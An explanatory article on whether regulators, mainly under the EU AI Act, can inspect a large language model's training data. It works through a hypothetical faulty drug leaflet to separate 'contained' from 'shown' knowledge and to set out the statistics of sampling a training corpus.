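# Can a regulator inspect the training data of a large language model, and what would show that the model knows something?

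## What there is to inspect, and three questions about what a model knows

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. It gets this ability from its training corpus, which is all the text and other material that its developer (the company or group that trains it) uses at any stage of training. For current models, the corpus contains trillions of words of web pages, scientific papers, program code and text written by other models.

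An AI regulator can have good reasons to inspect such a corpus. It may suspect that the corpus includes medical records or pirated novels, or it may want to trace a dangerous answer back to its source. The law gives some regulators the power to demand documents, and researchers have built searches, statistical tests and training experiments that could help. These methods do not all answer the same question, so it helps to understand first how text becomes a model and what remains to inspect.

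### From text to weights

Developers collect more data than they use. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory. After cleaning, the developers had a pool of 9 trillion tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, each a word or part of one. They drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from that pool. Along the way they removed duplicates, but they also deliberately repeated some documents that they rated highly.

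The first and largest stage of training, pre-training, sets the weights, which are the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this with the token that really came next and computes a penalty:

penalty = −log p(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

Suppose the passage reads "the usual daily dose is 5 mg". If the model gave the token "5" a probability of 0.01, the penalty is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.9, it is about 0.1. The program shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty over a batch of passages, then repeats this with the next batch. The passage leaves only a small change to the weights, and every later batch changes them again. The procedure does not save a copy of the passage.

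Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers. The Olmo team trained on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for answers that pass a check. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3, less than one per cent of the 5.93 trillion in the main pre-training stage. It still strongly affects whether a user gets an answer or a refusal.

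The training stages overlap more than their names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and worked reasoning into a 100-billion-token stage that they count as part of building the base model. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another recent model, also lists "Instruction" as a category of pre-training data. An inspector who demanded only the post-training data would miss this material.

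Some training material never existed as a collected document. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek first trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding. A single final model then learns from the experts by writing text and being trained to bring its next-token probabilities closer to theirs. The final model writes this text moments before training on it, so a regulator can inspect the text only if the developer saved it.

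### What is left afterwards

The Olmo 3 team published nearly everything an inspector could examine: the source pools, the data mixes used in training, the code for cleaning and training, the training logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the finished models. Two recent models show why the other materials matter as well as the data.

The developer of A.X K2 planned a first training stage of about 8 trillion tokens but stopped it after 6.4 trillion. A document scheduled for the last fifth of that stage is in the data set but never reached the model, and a regulator could learn this only from the training records. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists the raw tokens for every source, the number of passes over them and the resulting total. Some rows show zero passes because the team catalogued those sources and then left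 them out. Somebody who read the list without the column of passes would conclude that the model had trained on them.

An inspector can also examine the model itself, but has to decide what counts as part of it. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, identify a language model with the mathematical function that its weights and architecture define. They treat everything around it as background conditions: the software that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking an output from the probabilities, hidden instructions from the developer, and filters that block certain outputs. An inspector who types questions into a public chatbot tests the model and these conditions together. An inspector who has the weights can run the model without the filters and see what changes.

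As for size, these are pre-training totals from recent developers that disclose them:

| Model | Tokens used | What to know about the figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion | The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 32 trillion |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | More than 15 trillion if other tokenizers cut the text |
| A.X K2 | about 8.2 trillion | Sum of all stages; the plan was about 9.8 trillion |
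| Olmo 3 | about 6 trillion | Drawn from a pool of 9 trillion |

Token counts from different models are not always comparable, as the Motif row shows. According to *Motif 3* (2026), the model's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so the same text yields fewer tokens.

A regulator could store a large model's training data, but no one person could read it all. The 5.93 trillion tokens of Olmo 3 take up 23.7 terabytes, or four bytes per token. At that rate, the DeepSeek corpus would take up around 130 terabytes, which would fit on a shelf of hard drives. If a token averages three-quarters of a word, a person reading the DeepSeek corpus at 250 words a minute without stopping would need roughly 190,000 years.

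A regulator also learns far less from a token count than it would from the data. Ettinger and colleagues class Alibaba's Qwen 3, Google's Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's R1 as "open-weight" models, whose developers publish the weights but not the training data. They add that the leading open work on reinforcement learning builds on such models. Harding and Sharadin call the training data of closed commercial models private, citing OpenAI's 2023 publication on GPT-4. A regulator therefore starts with no training data for the models it is most likely to worry about.

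### One leaflet, three questions

Suppose a drug maker publishes a leaflet that gives the daily dose of a heart medicine as 50 mg, when the right dose is 5 mg. The maker notices the error and withdraws the leaflet, but copies have been on the web for months, and patients now ask a language model about their medicines. A regulator could ask three questions.

1. Was the leaflet in the training corpus?
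2. Does the model hold the wrong dose?
3. Will it state that dose when someone asks?

The first question is about files, the second about the model's weights and the third about its behaviour. Answering one does not necessarily answer the next.

If the answer to the first question is yes, the inspector has found the leaflet in the data and confirmed that it is the faulty version, which takes some care because the corrected one shares nearly every word with it. The model may still not hold the wrong dose. A leaflet of 3,000 tokens is about one part in eleven billion of a 33-trillion-token corpus, and the corrected leaflet, pharmacy pages and medical handbooks all push the prediction after "daily dose" towards 5. Models also differ in how much they retain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion weights, was trained on almost as many tokens as the Pro version, with 1.6 trillion weights, but scores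 lower on tests of factual knowledge. Its developer attributes the gap to the smaller size. The comparison does not isolate single documents, and the two corpora may have differed, but it is some evidence against the idea that a model retains everything in its training data.

A no to the first question is just as inconclusive. The dose could have entered the training data through a patient's forum post, a translated copy, a news story about the withdrawal, or the outputs of a teacher model, if the developer trained this one on them.

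Suppose instead that the model does hold the wrong dose. It may still answer "5 mg" every time because it gives the right figure a much higher probability, or it may refuse to discuss doses because post-training taught it to send people to a pharmacist. A model whose weights retain nothing of the leaflet can still output "50 mg" by guessing, finding a surviving copy through a search tool, or repeating a number that the user typed in. The wrong dose appearing in an answer also doesn't prove that the leaflet was in the corpus, for the reasons given above about forum posts and news stories.

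The third question also needs careful wording. A model that answers "an early leaflet wrongly gave 50 mg; the correct dose is 5 mg" has stated the wrong dose, but it has helped the patient by correcting it. An inspector who only searched the answers for "50 mg" would count that answer as a failure.

### Contained knowledge and shown knowledge

Two definitions separate the second question from the third. **Contained knowledge** is information that some stated method can recover from the model, whether or not the model gives it when asked. **Shown knowledge** is information that the model gives in its output when asked in a stated way. Both definitions require a stated method because results depend on it. For example, others could check the finding that "the model did not give the dose in 200 attempts at these ten questions, with the filter off", but they could not check the claim that "the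 model does not know the dose".

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar but slightly different distinction. It measures knowledge by whether a scoring method ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, and it compares external methods, which use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, with internal methods, which may also use the model's intermediate computations. If a model gives "50 mg" a probability of one in a million, so that no user ever sees it, *Inside-Out* counts that probability as external evidence. Under the definitions above, it can be evidence of contained knowledge, but that knowledge is not shown.

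The idea that a system can know something without showing it is much older than language models. Cognitive scientists call the underlying knowledge competence and the behaviour performance. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), gives the example of infants, who drop their toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall. Poor motor control could explain that. When researchers instead showed infants puppet shows, the infants stared longer at objects floating in the air than at objects resting on a surface. They had expected the floating objects to fall, even though the way they handled toys didn't show it.

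Harding and Sharadin turn this into an account of what a model can do. Roughly, a model has a capability if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use quotation marks because they take no position on whether models really try anything. An output counts as a try at a task if it changes when the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant details do. For the leaflet, the answer should stay at 50 mg when the inspector rephrases the question and change when the question is about a different medicine, so a model that prints 50 mg for every drug would fail this test.

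This account helps explain what post-training does. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly leaves abilities in place and makes the model less likely to try, and they point out that fairly little further training undoes it. Similarly, a perfect output filter removes an ability from the product but not from the model. They also admit that if post-training worked so well that no prompt could bring out some behaviour, we would want to say that the ability was gone, yet "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. The definition of contained knowledge avoids this problem by requiring a method that recovers the information.

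Harding and Sharadin's account does not fit the regulator's needs on one point. They rightly discount memorised answers, because a model that has memorised an arithmetic test has not shown that it can add. In the case of the leaflet, however, the regulator is looking for memorisation.

Philosophers who study knowledge would object to the word "know" here, because the dose isn't 50 mg and most definitions don't allow anyone to know something false. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) compares five definitions and works out what each would require of a language model. Under one, knowledge is a true belief that fits with everything else the system believes. Others require a justification, a belief that aims at the truth, or a belief that leads to correct predictions. The fifth treats knowledge as a basic notion that can't be analyzed further, and is the only one that ties truth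 to the system that knows.

These standards can give different answers about the same model. Fierro and colleagues asked a small version of Meta's Llama 3 about the platypus. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. By the predictive standard it knows that platypuses are mammals, but by the strict true-belief standard it does not, because its answers contradict each other. Their survey of 105 people found no consensus on whether language models currently know things. Among philosophers, 54% said no and 11% said yes; among computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

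A regulator need not wait for them to agree. Contained and shown knowledge require neither truth nor belief, so a regulator can use these definitions when the information at issue is false. Under any of the five definitions, a model could still know that the withdrawn leaflet gave 50 mg, because that statement is true. The stricter standards are still useful. To establish the justified kind of knowledge, Fierro and colleagues would trace an answer to a training text that states it, or to sound reasoning. This makes the first question part of the second. A regulator would like to have such evidence but often won't.

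### Why a yes weighs more than a no

Suppose the model, with no search tool and no hint in the question, gives the dose as 50 mg and adds a clumsy sentence that appears only in the withdrawn leaflet. This answers the second question by showing that the information was in the weights, even if the model later refuses to give it.

The answer "50 mg" might not be a sound demonstration by itself, because doses tend to be round numbers. If a model with no information about the drug picked at random from ten common doses, including 50 mg, it would give that answer one time in ten. So the inspector should ask about comparable drugs to see how often the model guesses, and look for details that nobody would guess. Harding and Sharadin make the general point with an imaginary program that prints random tokens and, given enough attempts, will produce any answer.

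A model may fail to answer a question for many reasons besides missing information. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that reads the answers, and concludes that a single failed item does not establish why the model failed. Refusals and filters can also block an answer, or the model may produce it too rarely for a test to catch. If a model gives the wrong dose once in a hundred answers, an inspector who asks a hundred times has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of never seeing it. After three hundred tries that chance is still about 5%, so a rate of one per cent remains barely plausible even if the wrong dose never appears. At that rate, a service that answers the question a million times would give ten thousand wrong doses.

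A failure to answer is stronger evidence of missing knowledge when the inspector has ruled out other explanations. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught sign language, in case only the shape of their throats kept chimpanzees from using language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar, which made it much safer to conclude that the ability was missing. The equivalent for a model is elicitation, which can mean better prompts, more attempts, or fine-tuning (further training on a small chosen set of examples). If the model still never gives the wrong dose, that is decent evidence that it doesn't know it, but not proof. Gekhman and colleagues found answers that a model never produced in 1,000 attempts, although a test of its internal activity ranked them first.

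## What the law lets a regulator demand

Most laws on AI entitle a regulator only to the developer's description of its training data, such as a list of sources with rough sizes. A description can narrow the search for the withdrawn leaflet, but it can't establish whether the leaflet was in the corpus, because nobody describes trillions of tokens document by document. To find out, the regulator needs access to the data or someone it trusts to search the data.

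The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates "general-purpose AI models", a category that includes large language models, and calls their developers "providers". *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) counts the EU's powers under the Act among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, enforces these rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel developers to answer, whereas before it relied on their goodwill. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access.

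### What developers must write down

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to keep certain documents. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, lists four: technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a summary of the training data. Only the summary has to be public.

The technical documentation is the most detailed of these, and the AI Office can ask for it. Annex XI of the Act sets its minimum contents. In the 2024 text, the entry on data covers the data's type and origin, how the developer obtained, selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and the methods for spotting unsuitable sources. An inspector could learn from this that the developer took web pages from a certain period and removed pages that a quality filter scored badly. That would help the inspector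 judge how likely it is that the leaflet was in the training data, but the inspector would still be relying on the developer's account.

Some developers don't have to keep this file. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that open-source models can be exempt from parts of the documentation duty, unless they count as models with "systemic risk". The Act uses this term for the most capable models, whose failures could do harm across the Union. The copyright policy and the public summary are still compulsory for everyone.

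Developers must write the summary on a template from the Commission. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary has three parts. The first identifies the model and gives the amount of each type of content within broad ranges. The second lists the sources: public data sets, private data sets, material from the developer's own web crawlers, users' data and synthetic data. The third describes the data processing, including the removal of illegal content. For crawled material, the developer must name its crawlers, give the collection period and list the top 10% of the domains it crawled. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

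If the drug maker's website is on that list, the inspector knows that the crawler took something from the site, but not whether it took the leaflet or whether the leaflet was still in the data after cleaning. The inspector learns even less if the site isn't on the list, because the list omits up to 90% of the domains by design. Those could easily include a small company's website or the patient forum where somebody copied out the dose.

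The template has other gaps. A company that fine-tunes another's model and becomes the provider of the result has to summarize only the data used for the modification. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 need no summary until 2 August 2027, so for now a fine-tuned model may have a complete summary while its base model, which accounts for nearly all of the training data, has none. Developers of these older models may also leave out information that they no longer have or that would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they state and justify the omission.

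Open Future, an organisation that had proposed its own design for the template, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted approximate ranges instead of the exact sizes and compositions Open Future had asked for. But it credits the template with covering every stage from pre-training to post-training. That coverage matters because developers put similar material into several stages, as they did with Olmo 3 and A.X K2.

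### How well they have written it

The duty to publish a summary of training content had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not yet enforce it in January 2026, when Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), they reported finding only four, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), they suspected the large companies of taking advantage of the lack of enforcement.

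Their study graded the five documents against 242 metrics, each a narrow question such as whether the developer gave a contact address. An evaluator scored each metric 0, 0.5 or 1 and multiplied the score by a weight for importance. The weighted scores were averaged for each section of the template, and the section averages were combined into two overall figures. "Transparency" combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while "usefulness" combines accessibility and comprehension, because the summary's legal purpose is to help people exercise their rights.

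Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored highest, with 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33.3% and 24.5%. Microsoft should have stated in the Phi-4 document whether it used public data, but instead gave an assurance that it follows the law on personal information.

The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of the three researchers work, has continued the grading. It had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 by early December, 64 of them with grades. These are some of the results:

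| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta has a transparency grade above C+. The Lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but for which it could not find one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That count may be low, because the December list includes no models from Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei or the other Chinese companies that the Lab singled out in August for publishing nothing.

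The omissions are more informative than the grades. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no developer named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most developers mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many of them train on, but did not give the version. Common Crawl issues a new version for each collection period, so an inspector who knew the version could look for the leaflet there without asking the developer for anything. Otherwise, the inspector has to check every version from the months when the leaflet was online, and a match would still not show that the developer used that version.

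The grades are the researchers' judgement, not a legal finding, and the method treats optional fields as compulsory. One person did the scoring and a second checked it with the first, so the lack of recorded disagreement is weak evidence that others would score the same way. SmolLM3 lost points because its developer left out one field about synthetic data and put the information in the next one. The deduction is fair as a criticism of how the form was filled in, but it is little evidence of how open the developer was. A more serious problem for a regulator is that the graders didn't have the corpora to check the summaries against, so a developer that invented a complete list of sources could get a high grade.

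In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) objects more generally that knowing the composition of a data set won't bring accountability while the practices, standards and reasons behind it stay hidden. A source list doesn't explain why the developer's filter kept a leaflet that a pharmacist would have thrown out.

### Asking for more

Under the law, as published on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a developer for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Article 55 sets extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. The developer "shall supply the information requested", and is responsible for errors even if its lawyers wrote the reply.

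The Commission used this power within weeks. According to Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, it sent two groups of requests. The first concerned the safety and security of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with copyright rules.

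Accounts differ on when the Commission sent the requests and why it chose the 30-odd companies. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date looks likelier, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the Office and 29 August was a Saturday. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reports that Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about the action on LinkedIn that weekend, which may explain the later date. Arab48 links the companies to safety measures, while Mondaq links them to missing summaries. Mondaq's account is more specific about the Commission's reasons and fits what the Dublin lab had found missing earlier that month.

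The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient because Article 91 does not give companies the option to ignore a request. Mondaq explains that a separate set of rules for AI systems does let a company ignore a simple request, though the company risks a fine if it replies with false information.

Arab48 reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and that a request does not by itself establish an infringement. The replies are not public, but there is some indirect evidence that the pressure led more developers to publish summaries. In early August the Lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax, and by December its list also included DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The requests and the start of enforcement are both plausible causes, but the Lab may also have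 found documents it had missed, since it describes them as very hard to find.

Sources also disagree on the penalty for ignoring a request. Mondaq gives a maximum of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, while Christoph gives 1% or €7.5 million. Mondaq's figures look right, because the 2024 text of Article 101 sets the same maximum for failing to answer as for other breaches by providers of general-purpose models. The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which covers giving false information to national authorities about AI systems. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

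The threat of a fine makes a formal reply better evidence than a company's blog post, but how much better depends on the chance of being caught. The Commission can punish a developer for omitting a source only if it finds out, either from a whistleblower, which may be the most likely way, or by looking at the data. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers.

### Whether the power to evaluate a model reaches its data

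Article 92 goes further and lets the Commission evaluate a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may do this to assess compliance when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The office may appoint independent experts, and the Commission may request access "to the general-purpose AI model concerned" through a programming interface or other technical means, "including source code".

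Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand broad access to a model. This may include the weights, the source code, internal access, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's employees have, and beyond. The developer must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that the developer doesn't see what the inspectors are doing.

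The training corpus is not on the list, but a lawyer could argue on several grounds that a regulator can demand it. The list is open, since it says access "may include" these items. Employees who prepare training data have access to it, and many developers presumably have internal tools for searching it, so employee-level access could cover both. Article 2(4) obliges the developer to give access to "all the elements of the general-purpose AI model concerned which are necessary" for the evaluation's objectives. One objective is to check compliance with Article 53, and nobody can check whether a training summary is true without seeing at least some of the training data.

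The opposing argument is that the corpus is not part of the model. Every item on the list is part of a model or of the machinery for running one, whereas the corpus is the material the developer made the model from. Training saves no copy of the text, and the finished model still runs after the corpus is deleted. On this view, "all the elements of the model" doesn't include the corpus. Implementing rules also can't enlarge the power they implement, and Article 92 refers to access to the model. Finally, the legislators used the term "training data sets" in another article of the same Act, so they could have used it in Article 92 if they had meant to include them.

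Statements about the Commission's role suggest the same. *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, by another law firm, WilmerHale, advises that the Commission "will not perform content-level audits". Similarly, under recital 108 of the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, the AI Office should monitor the copyright policy and the summary without assessing the training data work by work. But recitals guide interpretation and don't override the articles. This recital also concerns copyright compliance, so it doesn't rule out inspecting the data for another reason, such as to search for instructions on making pathogens.

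The narrow reading of Article 92 seems better. Article 91 is the more promising route to the corpus, because it covers "information" and does not tie that word to the model. If the regulator demanded the whole corpus, the developer could object that so much can't be necessary. A demand for the result of one search, or for a few thousand documents from one source, would be harder to refuse. But if the developer runs the search, the regulator is again relying on the developer's word.

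The Commission might also struggle to justify a request for the leaflet, because both articles limit it to questions of compliance with the Act or systemic risk. A wrong dose in one leaflet is dangerous to patients, but it's hard to see which Article 53 duty a developer would break by training on it, and an error about one medicine is unlikely to be a systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger case if the drug maker had reserved its copyright against such use, or if the training data of a very capable model contained many faulty medical texts. So the Office might not obtain the leaflet even if a court read "access" as broadly as possible.

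Even without the corpus, an evaluation could let the inspector do more than question the model with the filters off. If "source code" covers the programs that cleaned the data as well as those that run the model, the inspector could run the leaflet through the quality filter and see whether it passes. A rejection would be decent evidence that this copy never reached the model, provided that the code is the version the developer used, but a pass wouldn't prove that the leaflet was ever in the pool.

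Time and staff also limit what the Office can do. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, including a request for information, restarts that period, up to ten years in total, not counting time in court. A developer may no longer have the data by then. Christoph describes the unit that supervises the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as smaller. The regulation narrows that pool further by having the Commission consider an expert's ties to the developer, including contracts over at least the previous 12 months. Christoph cites a proposal by the group Pour Demain for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

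### Where EU law does name the data

The other article, Article 74(12), concerns "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or decide on credit. The 2024 text explicitly gives market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check whether products meet the rules, full access to the training, validation and testing data sets themselves. They can have this access remotely, but only where relevant and limited to what their tasks require.

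An authority would struggle to use the power in Article 74 until the rules that define and govern high-risk systems apply, because the power covers only those systems. A 2026 amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The power itself may formally exist already, because Article 74 is in a separate chapter on market surveillance, whose general start date in the 2024 Act was 2 August 2026.

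The AI Office can probably demand access to the data sets too. The original Article 75 gave the Office all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which would have included this access, over a system whose developer also built the general-purpose model inside it. Mondaq reports that the amended version gives the Office exclusive competence over such systems and over those built into very large online platforms and search engines, and that a new Article 75a lets it inspect premises and interview people. It would be odd if the Office had taken over the national authorities' job without their access to data, but this inference needs checking against the amended wording before anyone relies on it in a dispute.

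Suppose the Office does have the power, and a company builds a hiring tool on its own language model. The Office asks for the data sets "used for the development" of the tool. In ordinary English these include the trillions of tokens in pre-training, because the tool wouldn't exist without them. The company will answer that they include only the examples it used to turn the model into a hiring tool, which would exclude most of the corpus. A general chatbot doesn't become a high-risk system merely because patients ask it about their pills, so the Office probably couldn't demand the leaflet.

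### Trade secrets

Developers usually object that the composition of their training data is a trade secret. The objection has some merit, since competitors could learn from seeing what goes into a good training set, but its strength depends on who would see the information.

In the EU, trade secrecy has mainly limited what the public sees. According to the Commission's FAQ, the template for public summaries of training data asks for more detail about some sources than others in order to protect trade secrets. The implementing regulation covers material given to the regulator. It requires outside experts to keep what they see confidential and have suitable security, and it requires the Commission to protect business secrets in its files. A company that claims confidentiality may have to justify the claim for each document and supply a redacted version with a short description of each item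 it removed. If it doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

All of these provisions assume that the regulator already has the secret. Trade secrecy alone is therefore not enough to refuse a request from the Commission, though a developer can still argue that a particular request goes beyond what is necessary. The federal court in the New York copyright litigation against OpenAI took a similar approach when it let the plaintiffs' experts inspect training data under controlled conditions.

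California's law is more vulnerable to the trade-secret objection because it requires publication. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data on their websites, including the sources or owners of the data sets and the number of data points, which they may give in ranges. Elon Musk's xAI sued the state in December 2025, arguing, among other things, that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. The trade-secret argument depends on publication destroying the secret's value, so it would be much weaker against a law that let a state official examine the same information in confidence.

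But AB 2013 gives the California authorities no right to inspect the training data. They get the same description as everybody else.

### New York and Britain

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the developers of the most advanced models. The office enforces duties concerning safety plans and incident reports. It may learn a good deal about how a company tests for dangerous abilities, but the Act doesn't set it up to inspect training data, and it will again receive the developer's own account. China's rules, by contrast, call for sampling the data itself.

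The United Kingdom has no general AI law of this kind. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, is the UK regulator that has looked most closely at training data. Its legal powers are in one respect stronger than the AI Office's, because under the Data Protection Act 2018 it can issue an assessment notice requiring an organisation to let ICO staff enter premises and examine documents, equipment and the handling of personal data. Since a corpus of web pages is bound to contain names and other personal details, the ICO could use that power to see the data. It could do so only for data protection purposes, so a drug leaflet that names no patient would give it no reason to look.

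The ICO's published work has mostly concerned what developers tell people. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (Almond, 2024), an ICO director reported a "serious lack of transparency", especially about training data, after a consultation with more than 200 responses. The ICO then supervised the leading developers in a two-year programme and published its findings in October 2026. According to the National Law Review's summary, privacy information was often too technical and hard to find, companies had thought too little about the effects on individuals, and they had trouble answering people who asked about their own data because they couldn't easily find a given person in a large data set. Several major developers improved their practices or promised to. The findings describe the companies' knowledge and procedures but don't list what was in the data.

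Many developers do not sufficiently understand whether their training data contains personal data. A regulator that legally demands information can get only what the company knows or is willing to find out. If a developer can't tell whether its corpus contains people's names, it probably can't tell whether it contains the leaflet either, and "we don't know" would be a truthful and complete reply until somebody searches the files.

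## Sampling and searching a training corpus

A regulator that has obtained the files can read a random sample of documents or search the whole corpus for particular text. Sampling shows roughly how much of the corpus is bad, even if nobody knew beforehand what the bad documents would look like. Searching can find a single document among billions, but the regulator has to know which words to look for.

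### China's sampling rules

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, sets minimum sample sizes and pass rates for the training data of public AI services. People must check at least 4,000 items drawn at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. Software must check at least 10% of the corpus, using keywords and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and at least 98% must pass. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert the state to age discrimination and copyright infringement.

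The faulty leaflet should fail because the list includes false and harmful information and, for medical information services, content that is grossly inconsistent with common scientific knowledge.

A company may carry out the assessment itself, and its senior managers then sign the report. As in Europe, the authorities receive the developer's own account, but this one describes a measurement that an inspector with the data could repeat.

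*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, took effect on 1 November 2025. It keeps TC260's figures but applies them separately to text, images, audio and video, so a developer can't use clean text to offset a bad image collection. It also puts the figures in an appendix marked "for Reference", whereas TC260 had listed them as requirements. The main text still requires developers to filter all training data and to reject any source, such as a website or an open data set, if random sampling shows that more than 5% of its content contains illegal or unhealthy information. It does not set the sample size.

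Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

### What a random sample shows

A sample of 4,000 is large enough to test a 96% pass mark. If 160 items fail, the most the rules allow, the true share of bad items is probably between 3.4% and 4.6%. The size of the corpus hardly affects this range, just as a poll of 4,000 voters is about as precise in a large country as in a small one.

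But a corpus of 10 billion documents could contain 400 million bad ones, or 4%, and still pass. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens in the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. At that ratio, 10 billion documents would have about 15 trillion tokens, less than half of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

Even a perfect result leaves room for many bad documents. The arithmetic is the same as for a model that never gives the wrong dose in 300 answers. If a share p of the corpus is bad, n random items are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, and setting that to 5% gives the largest bad share that is still plausible:

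(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If all 4,000 sampled items are clean, p is about 0.075%, and the inspector can be 95% confident that the bad share of the corpus is no higher than that. A corpus of 10 billion documents could still contain 7.5 million bad ones.

The same formula gives the number of random draws that an inspector needs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad document:

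| Bad documents among 10 billion | Draws needed |
| --- | --- |
| 100 million | about 300 |
| 7.5 million | about 4,000 |
| 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 250 | about 120 million |
| 1 | 9.5 billion |

The last row assumes the inspector never draws the same document twice. At one minute per document, one person working full-time could check 4,000 documents in under two weeks but would need about 1,250 years to check 120 million.

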